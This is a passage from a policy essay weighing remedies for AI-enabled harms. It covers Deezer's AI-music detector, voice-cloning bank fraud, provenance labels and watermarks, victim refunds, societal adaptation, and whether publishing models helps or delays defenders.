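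Deezer's remedy passes several of the five tests. One company applies it to every listener, at a cost it can afford, and the music stays available to anyone who searches for it. By the end of 2026, users will also be able to hide AI tracks from search results. The remedy doesn't stop people from making or uploading the tracks. Uploads grew about ninefold while it was in force. Uploaders may hardly notice it if they send the same tracks to many services at once.

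Detecting AI music also does less against fraud in general than readers might expect from the 85% figure. In 2025, 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1 to 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for roughly 11 to 32% of the fraud. Even a perfect detector of AI music would have missed the rest, which used other music, so Deezer also needs its separate check for fraudulent streams.

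The detector is less certain to keep working. Deezer can add a new generator once it has examples of its output, and it says the detector is getting better at recognising unfamiliar generators. But fraudsters can also learn from the detector, as forgers could from Grover's, because Deezer now lets anyone scan a playlist for AI music. A fraudster could probably upload variations of a track to another service, scan them and keep the ones that pass.

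### Why the same detector would fail on the telephone

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With 180,000 uploads a day, half of them made by AI, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones, so nearly every flag would be correct.

Suppose a telephone company used an equally accurate detector on 100 million calls a day, of which 100 came from fraudsters with cloned voices. The detector would catch nearly all 100 but also flag up to 10,000 genuine calls, so as few as one warning in a hundred would be correct. Customers would soon ignore the warnings. The company would also have to listen to everyone's calls, an objection that Shevlane and Dafoe raised in 2020.

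Detection works for Deezer partly because AI tracks are so common there, and partly because Deezer can take its time acting on a flag. If it wrongly pays for a stream, it loses a fraction of a cent, whereas the victim of a phone scam may send their savings within the hour.

Provenance labels help an honest photographer prove that a picture is genuine. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the picture's origin and edits, and a viewer's software checks the signature. Without such proof, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake. But a missing label proves little, since most genuine pictures have none and anyone can remove a label by taking a screenshot.

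Developers can also put a watermark, a hidden signal, into a model's output, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine. The provider of a hosted model can watermark everything it produces, but a person who runs open weights can often leave the watermark out. India strengthened its rules on labelling and tracing synthetic material in 2026, according to Seth. Such rules affect honest companies far more than fraudsters. Labels help victims of sexual deepfakes least, because a picture marked as fake can still humiliate them.

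### Preventing, shortening and compensating

A software patch prevents attacks, while many remedies for social harms begin only after the harm has started, and different people have to carry them out.

| Remedy | Effect on the harm | Weakest test | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring voice logins | Prevents it | Keeping the useful function | Banks |
| Call-back checks | Prevents it, if made before payment | Central distribution | The person who receives the call |
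| Image matching | Prevents new uploads of a known picture | Attackers who adapt | Victims and participating platforms |
| Removal within 48 hours | Shortens it | Removing the weakness | Victims, who must find the picture, and platforms |
| Deezer's detector | Limits the audience and helps keep royalties from fraudsters | Attackers who adapt | Deezer |
| Freezing a transfer | Shortens or reverses it | Removing the weakness | Banks and investigators |
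| Refunds | Compensates for it | Removing the weakness | Banks or taxpayers |

Late remedies work fairly well when the harm is a loss of money, but a sexual deepfake can't be taken back once a victim's colleagues have seen it. After Fideuram's controls raised the alarm, a Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million, and Milan prosecutors working with magistrates in Lisbon intercepted another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, according to il Giornale. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the total recovered at roughly €53 million, or 56%. The thieves converted some €36 million into cryptocurrencies, and it is still missing. An FBI programme that warns fraud victims has reached more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by over $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

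*Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that American rules protect people when a thief takes money from their account, but generally not when a fraudster persuades them to send it. A fraudster can use a cloned voice to get a victim to authorise a payment, and the victim then generally bears the loss. According to AARP, which represents older Americans, older adults bore $352 million of the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025.

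Britain divides the cost differently. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most victims of such frauds, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. This gives banks a reason to delay suspicious payments and insist on call-backs. Publishing a flaw was meant to put similar pressure on software makers.

Neither arrangement requires the developer of the voice model to pay. When Ines reports a flaw in Larkpage, the company that made the mistake writes the patch. But banks, families and telephone companies have to find the remedy for a published voice model, and the publisher has no particular reason to care how long they take.

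### Adapting without a patch

An optimist could reply that the five tests are too strict, since societies have reduced many harms without anything like a patch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, even though the underlying weakness, that a car can kill a person, remained.

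Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which models exist and who can use them will become harder as more developers can afford to train them. Societies should therefore also reduce the harm a given model does once people have it. They can make harmful use harder or riskier, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For fraudulent emails that try to steal company secrets, their examples include hiding staff contact details, requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, and planting false documents for thieves to find.

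Several weak remedies can add up to a strong one. Suppose call-backs stop 60% of voice frauds, banks stop half of the remaining payments, and investigators recover half of what still gets through. Victims then lose 10% of what they would have lost otherwise (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). This optimistically assumes that the remedies fail independently, but a fraudster who can talk someone out of a call-back may also persuade them to ignore the bank's warning. Still, the remedies together could approach what a patch achieves, although each would fail the first test on its own.

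This reply is convincing for fraud, because a thief has to complete several steps between calling the victim and getting the money, and someone could interfere at each one. It is much weaker for sexual deepfakes, where making the picture and sending it to one group of classmates may be enough to do the harm.

Adaptation is also difficult because it is slow. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that governments took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, so many generations of tools may appear before a society adapts, even if it succeeds within ten years. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend staged release to give society more time.

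### Whether publishing a tool speeds up adaptation

Supporters of release could answer that people ignore warnings until the danger is real. Most SQL Server owners installed the patch only after Slammer, and some banks were still accepting voiceprints long after OpenAI had urged them to stop. If people act only once a working tool is public, withholding it just delays their adaptation.

That can be true without being a reason to publish. Suppose banks need 18 months to retire voice logins once they start, and attackers will get an equally good cloning tool from another source in six months.

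| What the developer does | When banks start | When attackers have the tool | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the tool | Now | Now | 18 |
| Warns and withholds it, and banks listen | Now | Month 6 | 12 |
| Warns and withholds it, and banks wait for attacks | Month 6 | Month 6 | 18 |

If the banks heed the warning, withholding the tool reduces their exposure by six months. If they ignore it, the same 18 months of exposure start later. Publication is better than a warning the banks heed only if it leads them to finish in under 12 months instead of 18. In general, publication has to shorten the work by more time than the delay would have given them. That is possible when attackers are about to get the tool anyway, because withholding it would then delay them very little.

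OpenAI tried to get people to start adapting to voice cloning without releasing Voice Engine. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023 and previewed it publicly to raise awareness. The persistence of voice logins shows that this was not enough by itself. But other companies were selling voice cloning throughout those months, and anyone could download VibeVoice from August 2025, so publicly available tools had not brought about full adaptation quickly either.

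Blaze's case is better evidence for publication, since the trade had kept the flaw quiet for half a century and done nothing about it. But his warning was hard to separate from the method, because a building manager who understood the weakness could work out how to exploit it. The developer of a voice-cloning model can separate the two easily, because a bank manager who hears a convincing imitation of their own voice learns what they need to know without receiving the model.

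Awareness also protects people less than Hugh Zhang hoped when he proposed it as the defence against GPT-2. In a survey Deezer commissioned in November 2025, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI-generated songs and one real one, and 97% could not tell them apart. If they had to judge each song separately, one in eight would have got all three right by guessing at random, so many of them must have been confidently wrong or have declined to guess. Music generators had been widely available for more than a year by then, and listening to their output had evidently not taught people to recognise it.

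Publication could still help the specialists who build detectors, because they need examples of a tool's output and open weights let them generate as many as they like. But they can often get enough examples from a hosted model. Deezer's detector recognises music from Suno and Udio, commercial services that run their current models on their own computers. A developer can also give detector makers as much output as they ask for and let them test against the hosted model before the public can use it.
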